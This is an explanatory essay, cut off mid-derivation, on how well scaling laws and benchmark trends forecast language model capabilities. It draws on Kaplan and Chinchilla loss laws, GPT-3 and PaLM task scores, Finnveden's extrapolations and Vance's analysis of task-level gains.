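# Can Scaling Trends in Language Models Forecast Their Near-Future Capabilities?

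## What does a scaling plot show, and what does a forecast from it assume?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Developers make one by training a neural network on a very large amount of text. The network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the prediction error. Larger networks trained on more text generally perform better, and the improvement is regular enough to plot as a curve. A scaling plot shows each model as a point, with a measure of its size on the horizontal axis and a measure of its performance on the vertical axis. Extending the curve to the right gives a forecast for models that nobody has trained yet.

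The engineers who plan training runs want such forecasts. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, point out that economists and governments also want to know in advance what the next models can do, for purposes such as regulation and taxation. How useful the curves are to them depends on what is on the axes and on several assumptions that the plot does not show.

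### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

The usual measure of a model's size is N, its number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. The amount of training text, D, is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text that averaged 1.4 tokens per word. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, and is roughly 6ND. For each token, running the network takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

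The most direct measure of performance is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−1.94, or about one in seven, for the correct token. The loss depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so losses are not directly comparable when either differs.

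### The logarithmic axis

Nearly all scaling plots have a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each equal step multiplies the value by a fixed amount, usually ten, rather than adding a fixed amount. The distance from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters therefore equals the distance from 10 billion to 100 billion. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude. Plots use this axis because model sizes vary too widely to show clearly on an ordinary one. The GPT-3 series alone runs from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, a little over three orders of magnitude.

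On a logarithmic horizontal axis, a straight line means that each equal gain takes a larger increase in scale than the last. Suppose a test score rises by 10 points per order of magnitude. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters gains 10 points for 9 billion extra parameters. The next 10 points take 90 billion more, and the 10 after that take 900 billion. It also matters whether the axis shows parameters or compute, because if a developer increases the training text in proportion to the model, ten times the parameters means a hundred times the compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay on diminishing returns to scale, gives figures of about 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP for the training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. The three models are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, because each of the later two took roughly 70 times the compute of the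 one before.

### Two laws for loss

Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out those that merely encode the vocabulary) and found that, with enough data, loss follows a power law in size:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Taking logarithms of both sides turns this formula into a straight line with slope −0.076, which is why authors plot loss with both axes logarithmic. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, which cuts it by 5%. The formula gives a loss of 2.38 at 1 billion parameters, 1.99 at 10 billion and 1.67 at 100 billion. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same percentage, but the absolute reduction gets smaller. A companion law for compute has an exponent of only 0.050. Forethought calculates that halving the loss under that law takes about a million times as much compute.

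A pure power law predicts that loss will keep falling towards zero, but loss cannot reach zero because natural text is partly unpredictable even to an ideal reader. Kaplan and colleagues noted this and estimated that their laws would fail at or before about 10^12 parameters, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the missing floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted what people now call the Chinchilla law, after the model they went on to build:

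L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of the text itself. The middle term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the last term is the loss added by limited training data. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table gives the law's predicted loss for that combination and for tenfold increases.

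| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.86 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Increasing the parameters tenfold on the same data lowers the loss from about 1.94 to about 1.89. Adding more parameters could not bring it below 1.85 without more text, because the data term doesn't change. A plot of loss against parameter count therefore depends on an unstated assumption about the amount of training data.

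The constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding the exponents for print had added further error. Their version is 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. It predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.93 with ten times the parameters, so the two versions hardly differ near the data. Their floors differ more, so further scaling could remove 0.25 of Chinchilla's loss under the original constants but only 0.16 under the corrected ones.

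The choice of formula matters even more. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a short post from the months after the Chinchilla paper, restates both laws as functions of compute and adjusts them for comparison. At 10^20 FLOP, the two laws give losses of 2.64 and 2.61. At 10^30 FLOP, the pure power law gives 0.83 and the law with a floor gives 1.72. Anyone with data only from models around 10^20 FLOP would have had trouble telling the two laws apart.

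### Benchmarks, chance level and the S-shaped curve

Most people outside the field care whether a model can answer a medical question or write a working program, not what its loss is. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. One widely used benchmark is MMLU, from Hendrycks and colleagues' *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Untrained crowd workers got 34.5% right, and the designers estimated that experts would get about 89.8%.

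Testers commonly use few-shot prompting. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, defines this as putting some worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into the model's input before the real question. The examples only show the model what kind of answer the task calls for; they do not change its parameters.

MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25%. This is the chance level, and it is the true zero of the scale. A model of 1 billion parameters from the Chinchilla family scored exactly 25% when it had to name the letter of the right option, according to *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), while the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored 67.6%. A score therefore has a bottom it can sit on and a top it cannot pass, and a straight line has neither. The usual replacement is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve,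 and the usual sigmoid is the logistic function:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the logarithm of size or compute. The floor is normally the chance level. The ceiling is the score at which the curve levels off, which may be below 100% if, for example, some questions have wrong answer keys. The midpoint m is the x at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and k is the steepness. Suppose a four-option test has a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and a steepness of 2 per order of magnitude. The score is 26% two orders of magnitude below the midpoint, 34% one order below, 62.5% at the midpoint, 91% one order above and 99% two orders above, so the same curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

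The logit is the inverse of the logistic function. To apply it, a forecaster rescales the score to p, its fraction of the distance from floor to ceiling, and takes ln(p / (1 − p)). If the score follows a logistic curve, the result is k(x − m), a straight line that is easy to fit. But the rescaling requires the floor and ceiling, so the forecaster has to know both or estimate them along with k and m.

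### The chain behind a capability forecast

To get from a planned training run to a statement such as "models will be able to do this job by a certain year", a forecaster needs four links:

1. from inputs (parameters, data, compute) to loss;
2. from loss to a benchmark score;
3. from a benchmark score to real ability;
4. from inputs to a calendar date.

A plot of scores against parameter count combines two steps, from inputs to loss and from loss to score, into a single curve. This saves work, but when a forecast is wrong, the curve doesn't show which step failed.

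The relation between inputs and loss is the best established. Schaeffer and colleagues describe it as better established than the prediction of scores, and it has passed an expensive practical test. Hoffmann and colleagues used their fits of this relation to predict that Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, was about four times too large for the compute used to train it. They then trained Chinchilla with the same compute, a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task they measured.

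Still, nobody has derived these laws from first principles in a way that would predict where they stop holding. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different regimes can have different slopes. The natural way to test how far such a model extends is a back-test, which fits the curve to the weaker models only and then compares its predictions with the results of stronger ones. A close fit to the points already on the plot is much weaker evidence, because several different curves can usually fit the same points.

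Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, ran a back-test of this kind on loss. They fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. The law held for the larger model, provided they had tuned the training settings (learning rate and the like) thoroughly. They could not fit a law reliably with 16 combinations of settings per model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Fits to separate samples of runs agreed near the data but diverged beyond roughly one order of magnitude, mainly because each sample gave a different estimate of the loss floor.

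In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting method to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well. When extended to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the resulting curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of that spread comes from imperfect fitting programs and can be removed with better software. But in a synthetic example, they found a 75-fold difference between two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible one. So even predicting loss from compute, the strongest step in the forecast, is reliable only for a limited distance beyond the data.

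The other three are in dispute. A model's score depends on the scoring rule as well as on its loss. On a multiple-choice question, the tester takes the probability the model gives to each option, rescales these to sum to one, and awards a point if the right option comes out highest. A wrong option that gains probability as models grow can cancel the improvement on the right one. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. After rescaling, this was true of only 40%, and converting to right-or-wrong marks lowered the correlations again. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and judged that 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss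 fell. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that averages over many tasks are more predictable than single tasks, which may improve, stall or get worse with scale. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth gains in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", a concern that later work discussed as emergent abilities.

Forecasting capabilities also requires a step from a benchmark score to what a model can do for someone, and even a precise scaling law for loss does not help with that step. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as extracted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

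Finally, a scaling plot shows performance against scale, so to put a year on a forecast one has to assume how fast developers will increase compute and how fast their methods will improve. In January 2025, Forethought used estimates from the research institute Epoch AI that training compute grew fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months from compute alone and 11 months from both together. A forecaster who misjudges either rate gets the date wrong even if the curve is exactly right. Human experts who gave dates directly did not do well in this period either. They predicted a score of 63.4% on MMLU by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that in 2022.

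## Where do straight lines through the GPT-3 plots go wrong?

The GPT-3 paper gave forecasters benchmark scores for a series of models that differed in little except size, which the loss laws could not provide. OpenAI trained eight models of one design on 300 billion tokens each. The models had 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI called the largest GPT-3. Brown and colleagues tested all eight with several worked examples in the prompt (few-shot), with one (one-shot) and with none (zero-shot).

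### Eight models and 42 benchmarks

The paper's summary plot averages the scores on 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy. The average rises steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count in all three conditions, and fastest with few-shot prompting. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* reproduced the plot and noted that average accuracy increases with model size in every condition. Brown and colleagues offered the average only as a rough guide, which "should not be seen as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself".

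The individual tasks look much less alike. The table gives few-shot scores in percent for five of them, from the full results in the paper's appendix.

| Parameters | TriviaQA | SuperGLUE | Three-digit addition | Symbol insertion | ANLI, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 50.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 35.0 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 56.2 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 34.4 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 56.8 | 0.30 | 2.2 | 35.1 |
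| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 60.0 | 0.55 | 4.2 | 36.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 64.3 | 0.75 | 6.6 | 32.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 63.6 | 0.90 | 11.0 | 33.9 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 66.9 | 8.40 | 27.3 | 34.5 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 73.2 | 80.4 | 67.2 | 40.2 |

Scores climb fairly steadily on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tests. Accuracy on three-digit addition stays below 1% for the six smallest models, then reaches 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. In symbol insertion, a word-scrambling task, the model has to recover a word such as "reciprocal" from a version with stray spaces and punctuation between the letters. Scores on this task bend upward less abruptly than those for addition. ANLI asks whether a statement about a passage is true, false or neither. Guessing would score about 33%, and only the largest model clearly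 beats that.

The GPT-3 model sizes are unevenly spaced. The step from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters is a factor of 13, more than twice as wide on a logarithmic axis as any other step. OpenAI trained no model in between, so these data cannot show whether addition improved gradually over that stretch or all at once. Accuracy also depends on the prompt. GPT-3 got 34% on three-digit addition with no worked example, 66% with one and 80% with fifty, so a forecaster has to choose which of these three curves to extend.

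### A line and a logistic through the same two points

Suppose a model with 10^10 parameters scores 30% on a benchmark and one with 10^11 scores 45%. A straight line through these two points rises 15 points per order of magnitude. The same points determine a logistic curve if the forecaster assumes a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. The logits of 0.30 and 0.45 are −0.847 and −0.201, so the logit rises by 0.647 per order of magnitude and the curve reaches its midpoint of 50% near 10^11.3 parameters. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a floor of 25%, the chance level on a four-option test.

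| Parameters | Line | Logistic, floor 0% | Logistic, floor 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 15% | 18% | 26% |
| 10^10 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10^11 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 10^12 | 60% | 61% | 74% |
| 10^13 | 75% | 75% | 93% |
| 10^14 | 90% | 85% | 98% |
| 10^15 | 105% | 92% | 99.7% |

Between 10^10 and 10^13 parameters, the line and the first logistic stay within about a point of each other, so a back-test in that range could hardly distinguish them. The line reaches 90% at 10^14 parameters and passes 100%, which is impossible, before 10^15. The logistic reaches 90% only near 10^14.7, at five times the size, and 99% near 10^18.4. Reducing errors from one answer in ten to one in a hundred takes 3.7 orders of magnitude more parameters on the logistic, but 0.6 on the line. The line would therefore badly mislead anyone who needs a reliable system and not just a good average score.

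But a straight line sometimes gives a lower forecast than a logistic curve. If the benchmark has four options per question, a score of 30% is barely above guessing, and the move to 45% is the start of a steep climb. A logistic with a floor of 25% then gives 93% at 10^13 parameters, where the line gives 75%. If faulty answer keys instead cap the score at 90% and the floor is zero, the logistic through the same two points gives 72% at 10^13 and never quite reaches 90%. All these curves fit the data perfectly because each has two free parameters and there are only two data points.

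The real scores cause the same trouble. Even on TriviaQA, which looks well suited to a straight line, the forecast depends on which models the line passes through. A line through the smallest and largest GPT-3 models rises 20 points per order of magnitude and reaches 100% at about 4.5 trillion parameters. A line through the two largest models rises only 12 points per order of magnitude and reaches 100% at about 41 trillion. The two estimates differ by a factor of nine because the curve had already begun to flatten. Among the smaller models, scores had risen by 20 to 32 points per order of magnitude at each step.

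For three-digit addition, straight lines err in the other direction, giving predictions that are too low. GPT-3 scored 80.4%, but a line from the smallest model to the sixth smallest predicts 1.5%. A line through the sixth model and the next one, which has 13 billion parameters, predicts 38%. A logistic curve through those same two points predicts 99.9%.

### Tasks near a floor or a ceiling

*Predictions for GPT-N*, a short post from 2020, was an early attempt to forecast from the appendix task by task. It sorts 63 benchmarks, counting sub-types, by the shape of their trend against model size. Its author formally compared a linear with a polynomial trend in a few cases and judged the rest by eye. The post classifies TriviaQA, SuperGLUE, the science questions of ARC and several others as linear, and estimates the model size at which each would reach 100%. It classifies arithmetic as exponential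 and ANLI as "stepped, unclear". A large group, including the sentence-completion tests HellaSwag and LAMBADA, seemed to be levelling off. The author concluded that about half of the tested skills would probably not gain much from larger models, and warned that eight measurements over three orders of magnitude leave a great deal of uncertainty.

*Predictions for GPT-N* puts tasks in the levelling-off group even when their curves are flat for opposite reasons. GPT-3 scored 86% on LAMBADA with few-shot prompting, so it had little left to gain. On WiC, a yes-or-no test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, it scored 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. One commenter replied that some of these scores were already close to human performance or to 100%, and that any accuracy score has to level off eventually. Another suggested that some flat tasks might behave like arithmetic,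 showing no progress until a model passes a threshold.

The ANLI results show how little information scores at chance level contain. On the third round, the seven smaller models scored between 32.7% and 36.0%, with no clear ordering by size. A least-squares line through those seven points slopes slightly downward and predicts 33% for GPT-3, which scored 40%. The variation among the seven scores is noise, so it doesn't indicate where a rise will begin or whether there will be one.

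### Averages that hide tasks

Averaging smooths out such surprises, which is one reason the summary plot looks so regular. Between the last two models, three-digit addition gained 72 points and SuperGLUE gained 6. Reversed words, a task in which the model has to read a word spelled backwards, gained 0.02 points to reach 0.44%. Extending the average trend can suggest how much the next model will gain overall, but not which tasks the gains will come from.

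The shape of an averaged curve also depends partly on which tests are included and how they are weighted, and no weighting is neutral. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), a post on forecasting from these same results, that ten of the benchmarks were arithmetic, while the mean category had about 4.5. The mean score on those ten rose from 14% to 50% between the last two models, which alone adds more than 8 points to the average of all 42 benchmarks. When Finnveden averaged within each category first and then across categories, the curve bent upward much less at the right end. He did not consider equal category weights ideal either, because they count SuperGLUE's eight tests no more heavily than a single set of word analogies.

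### Size standing in for compute

All eight models trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest had 2,400 tokens per parameter and the largest had 1.7. Plotting against compute instead of parameters does not fix this, because with the number of tokens fixed, compute is proportional to parameters and the curve keeps its shape.

Finnveden argued that the small models in the GPT-3 plots were trained on far more text than is compute-efficient for their size, which made them disproportionately good compared with GPT-3. A line fitted to these scores therefore starts too high and rises too slowly to describe models trained on an efficient amount of text.

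Under the Chinchilla law, a model ten times the size of GPT-3 would have a loss only 0.03 lower than GPT-3's if it trained on the same 300 billion tokens, but 0.15 lower if it trained on ten times as much text.

### A loss law that changed

Plotting scores against loss avoids this problem, because the loss already reflects both the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. But a forecaster then needs a law to predict the loss of a future model, and the law available in 2020 was the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, which has no floor above zero.

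On the curves in *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, the loss under the pure power law falls 25%, from 1.76 to 1.32, between GPT-3's training compute and 10^26 FLOP. Under the law with a floor, it falls 8%, from 1.96 to 1.80. Someone who had fitted benchmark scores to the total loss would expect much less progress after switching to the law with a floor.

Whether that expectation would be right depends on whether the scores follow the total loss or only the reducible part, which is the part above the floor. Under the Chinchilla law, the reducible part falls by almost 60% over the same range. Finnveden argued in 2020 that benchmark errors would track this part, so scores could keep improving after the total loss had flattened out. A comment under the *Quick Note* cites some evidence for this from other kinds of generative model. When researchers fine-tuned such models as classifiers,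 the classifiers kept improving as the original loss approached its floor.

The levels of the two curves are only loosely comparable, because the original losses came from different texts and different kinds of token. When Finnveden tried to convert his own forecasts in 2022, he found the two losses "pretty incomparable". He was surprised that the Chinchilla law had a floor of 1.69 when he had seen an estimate of 0.7 for ideal text prediction. Much of the difference arose because the first figure is per token and the second is per character. A token usually covers several characters, so equally good predictions have a larger loss per token. The note is good evidence that the two laws have different shapes, but not of what loss a given model would have under each.

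### Finnveden's forecast of 2020

Many readers of the GPT-3 paper had imagined extending its graphs. Finnveden did so systematically and avoided several of the errors above. He used the few-shot results and grouped the benchmarks into the paper's 11 categories. To put different tests on one scale, he rescaled each score so that the bottom was the result of guessing or of always giving the most common answer, and the top was the best possible score. Nobody knew the best possible scores, so he guessed them. Where a human score was available, he set the maximum about 5% above it. For translation he had no good data and settled on 55 points of BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference version.

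His horizontal axis showed the logarithm of each GPT-3 model's loss on held-out text. Because a power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, he could mark parameters, data and compute along the same axis. This relies on a large assumption, which he stated, that two models with equal loss should do equally well on benchmarks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little. He was comfortable with this assumption and expected small deviations on individual benchmarks to cancel out.

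He then fitted both straight lines and sigmoids. The sigmoids ran from 0% to 100% of the rescaled score, with their midpoint at 50%. He fitted no straight lines to arithmetic, scrambling or ANLI, whose trends were plainly not linear, and no sigmoid to ANLI, where scores had barely begun to rise even with GPT-3. He thought the straight lines would reach scores above 90% too early. He thought the sigmoids were a better middle guess, but more likely to be too low than too high, because the data still looked fairly straight and a sigmoid had to start bending soon.

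To turn a loss into an amount of compute, Finnveden had to choose between two of Kaplan and colleagues' laws, one that predicts loss from compute alone and one that predicts it from parameters and data. The two conflict beyond roughly 10^12 parameters, where the first predicts a lower loss than the second allows for the same compute. Finnveden used the second law and assumed that large models would see each token once. He noted that another set of constants from the same paper would have made his compute estimates two to five times larger. GPT-3's training used about six times the compute that his method implied for its loss.

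On these assumptions, near-perfect scores across the benchmarks would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, costing about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that five or six orders would be enough, at $100 billion to $1 trillion, and that better software might cut the cost by a factor of ten. GPT-3 performed roughly as well as the trend from smaller models predicted. The sharp gains in arithmetic and scrambling did not change his view of the overall trend, because he thought these were narrow tasks that become easy once a model has learned the right method.

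### How the forecast fared against PaLM, PaLM 2 and GPT-4

The first real test came in April 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden added PaLM's scores to his graph without refitting the sigmoids he had fitted to the GPT-3 models. This back-tests the scores but not the loss, because Google had not published a loss he could use. He instead inferred PaLM's position on the horizontal axis from its size and amount of training data, using the old scaling law.

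The average across categories landed on the trend, but some individual categories did not. SuperGLUE was above its curve, while common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were on theirs. Question answering, the completion tasks and the Winograd tests, which ask what a pronoun refers to, fell below. ANLI, for which he had made no forecast in 2020, improved a great deal. He did not find that very surprising for a task that had just begun to climb an S-curve. He called the result for the average amusing but advised against reading much into it, because the categories were weighted arbitrarily.

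The step from GPT-3 to PaLM was also short. By the 6ND estimate of training compute, PaLM used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times as much as GPT-3, whereas GPT-3 used 13 times as much as the model before it. PaLM's step looks larger on the graph because GPT-3's loss was slightly worse than the scaling law predicted, which puts GPT-3 too far to the left.

By Finnveden's next update, the Chinchilla law had replaced the old one. In *PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2023), he rebuilt the horizontal axis as reducible loss under the new law. For PaLM, he put the parameters and tokens directly into the formula. For the GPT-3 models, he took the published loss, worked out the smallest model and data set that would reach it under the old law, and put those into the new one. Changing the assumed loss law moved the point at which the average sigmoid reached 90% from about 10^28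 FLOP to about 5 × 10^26, a factor of 20, before he added any new scores.

For PaLM 2, Google's next model, even the training compute was uncertain. CNBC had reported leaked figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, from which Finnveden derived a range of 3.9 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Google had published one-shot scores, so he compared them with the earlier models' one-shot scores. PaLM 2 was above or below trend in much the same categories as PaLM. Its average was slightly above the curve at the low end of the compute range and slightly below it at the high end. This is consistent with the forecast, but the test was easy to pass because the range was so wide.

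OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or data either, so he used an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP from Epoch AI. He could compare published scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks. GPT-4 did better than predicted on ARC and worse on WinoGrande, a larger set of pronoun questions, and DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic. It scored as predicted on HellaSwag, where the curve was still rising past GPT-3's score, although *Predictions for GPT-N* had listed HellaSwag among the tasks that more scale would not help much. The average of the four was again on trend, but with so few benchmarks, a large miss on any of them could have moved it.

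Finnveden noted that these averages could be read less favorably, because his curves projected the effect of more scale with the methods of 2020, and methods had since improved. The newer models should therefore have scored above trend. Allowing for this, he judged that PaLM looked somewhat below trend and that GPT-4, which also benefited from fine-tuning, was perhaps slightly below it. At the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms that Forethought used, the two years between GPT-3 and PaLM were worth a factor of nine, slightly more than the whole difference in compute between them. Either the curves overestimated the effect of scale or some other error, such as a ceiling set too low, explained the shortfall.

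None of these checks involved extrapolating far beyond the data. He had refitted the curves to include PaLM before he tested GPT-4, so GPT-4's estimated compute was only about eight times that of the largest model in the fit. The forecast of 90% was for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 25 times GPT-4's estimated compute.

The benchmarks were also becoming less useful for judging forecasts. On a test that models have almost solved, a sigmoid is nearly flat, so any strong model will score close to it whether or not the forecast was good. In his 2022 post, Finnveden expected newer and harder tests to be more informative, and named MMLU and BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks on which Google had also tested PaLM.

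## Did PaLM's gains on a task predict its next gains?

PaLM is better suited than the GPT-3 series to testing forecasts for single tasks. Google trained it at 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, on the same amount of text each time. The steps between sizes are factors of 7.8 and 8.7, which are almost equal on a logarithmic axis. If a task's score followed a straight line on that axis, its gain from the middle model to the largest would be about 6% bigger than its gain from the smallest to the middle one. Someone who had seen only the two smaller models' scores could therefore have used a straight line to predict the largest model's score on every task.

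### A smooth average and uneven tasks

In Google's announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) compared PaLM with DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla on 58 BIG-bench tasks that all three had been tested on. PaLM's average score rose in line with the logarithm of its size, as earlier models' scores had, and they took this as a sign that the gains from scale had not yet levelled off. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest PaLM also beat the average score of people who had tried the same tasks. Finnveden had likewise found that the average score on older benchmarks followed the trend, while scores in single categories fell above or below it.

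Performance on individual BIG-bench tasks was much less regular. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) sorted all 210 tasks by hand. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Performance on such a task stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance.

| Pattern across models | Tasks |
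|---|---|
| Rises smoothly with size | 58 |
| Near chance until one of the GPT-3 or LaMDA models | 25 |
| Near chance until one of the PaLM models | 42 |
| Near chance for every model | 45 |
| Other (noisy, unrelated to size, worse with size) | 40 |

Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* sorts 42 BIG-bench tasks by the size at which PaLM first rose above chance: 3 at 8 billion parameters, 14 at 62 billion and 25 at 540 billion. Those 25 are about 12% of all BIG-bench tasks, and a straight line through the two smaller models' scores would have predicted almost no gain on them.

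Predicting a jump for every flat task would not have worked either. There were 70 tasks on which no model before the largest PaLM had scored clearly above chance. The largest PaLM did so on 25 of them and stayed near chance on the other 45. Wei and colleagues compared the tasks' subject keywords and found no clear pattern in which kinds jump. They also sorted the tasks partly by judgment, because they had no fixed rule for what counts as near chance. As with GPT-3's arithmetic, some of the 25 jumps may have been gradual rises between the two largest sizes.

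A flat curve can mislead experts, as it did on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance. The GPT-3 paper had suggested that the model might do poorly because it reads text only from left to right, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM also reads only from left to right, but its score rose well above chance between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters.

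### Vance's test

In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (May 2022), Alyssa Vance tested whether a task that had just improved quickly would keep doing so. For each task, she calculated the gain from a small model to a medium one and the gain from the medium model to a large one. She then ran a linear regression of the later gains on the earlier ones. Its R² is the share of the variation in later gains that the earlier gains account for. It would be 1 if the earlier gains predicted the later ones perfectly and 0 if they were no help.

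PaLM's gain on a BIG-bench task predicted little of its next gain on that task, with an R² of 0.04, or a correlation of about 0.2. The result was similar on 30 older language tasks. For Gopher, the correlation between a task's gain up to 7 billion parameters and its gain from 7 billion to 280 billion was zero on BIG-bench and on the subjects of MMLU.

Gains on Gopher did not predict the change from Gopher to Chinchilla either, but this comparison does not test the effect of a larger model. Chinchilla is smaller than Gopher and improved because it was trained on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that it scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher on MMLU on average but did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

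Vance had expected fast progress on a task at one step to predict fast progress at the next, because some tasks would be easy and others hard. She wondered whether task scores might instead behave like a stock index, which rises over the years although nobody can predict its individual movements.

PaLM's scores on a separate group of tasks agree with her result. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) gives its scores with ordinary few-shot prompts at all three sizes on 13 arithmetic and common-sense tasks. The table shows six of these tasks, with scores in percent and gains in points.

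| Task | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Earlier gain | Later gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp (one-step word problems) | 41.8 | 87.9 | 94.1 | 46.1 | 6.2 |
| CSQA (common-sense questions) | 19.8 | 65.4 | 78.1 | 45.6 | 12.7 |
| SVAMP (varied word problems) | 15.1 | 48.2 | 69.4 | 33.1 | 21.2 |
| Date (working out dates) | 12.9 | 29.8 | 49.0 | 16.9 | 19.2 |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 19.3 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 6.3 | −0.4 |
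| MultiArith (multi-step word problems) | 4.2 | 7.3 | 42.2 | 3.1 | 34.9 |

Across all 13 tasks, the correlation between PaLM's earlier and later gains is −0.06. This number is fragile with so few tasks. Leaving out MultiArith alone raises it to 0.34, though R² is still only 0.12.

### Noise and the middle model

Many readers of Vance's post suspected noise. Although one MMLU subject has 1,534 questions, many have only about 100. A model with a true accuracy of 50% will typically score about 5 points too high or too low on 100 questions, compared with 1.3 points on 1,534. One commenter added that retraining the same model from a different random start would also change its scores.

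Vance replied that noise should make the correlation negative, not zero. The middle model's score is used to calculate both gains, so a score that is high by chance makes the earlier gain look bigger and the later one smaller. If scores were nothing but noise, the correlation would be −0.5. She simulated 60 tasks with different amounts of noise and found that a correlation of exactly zero was unusual.

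A simple model shows how unusual. Suppose each task has its own rate of improvement and gains the same amount at both steps. Let V be the variance of those gains across tasks and E the variance of the error in a single score. Then

correlation = (V − E) / (V + 2E)

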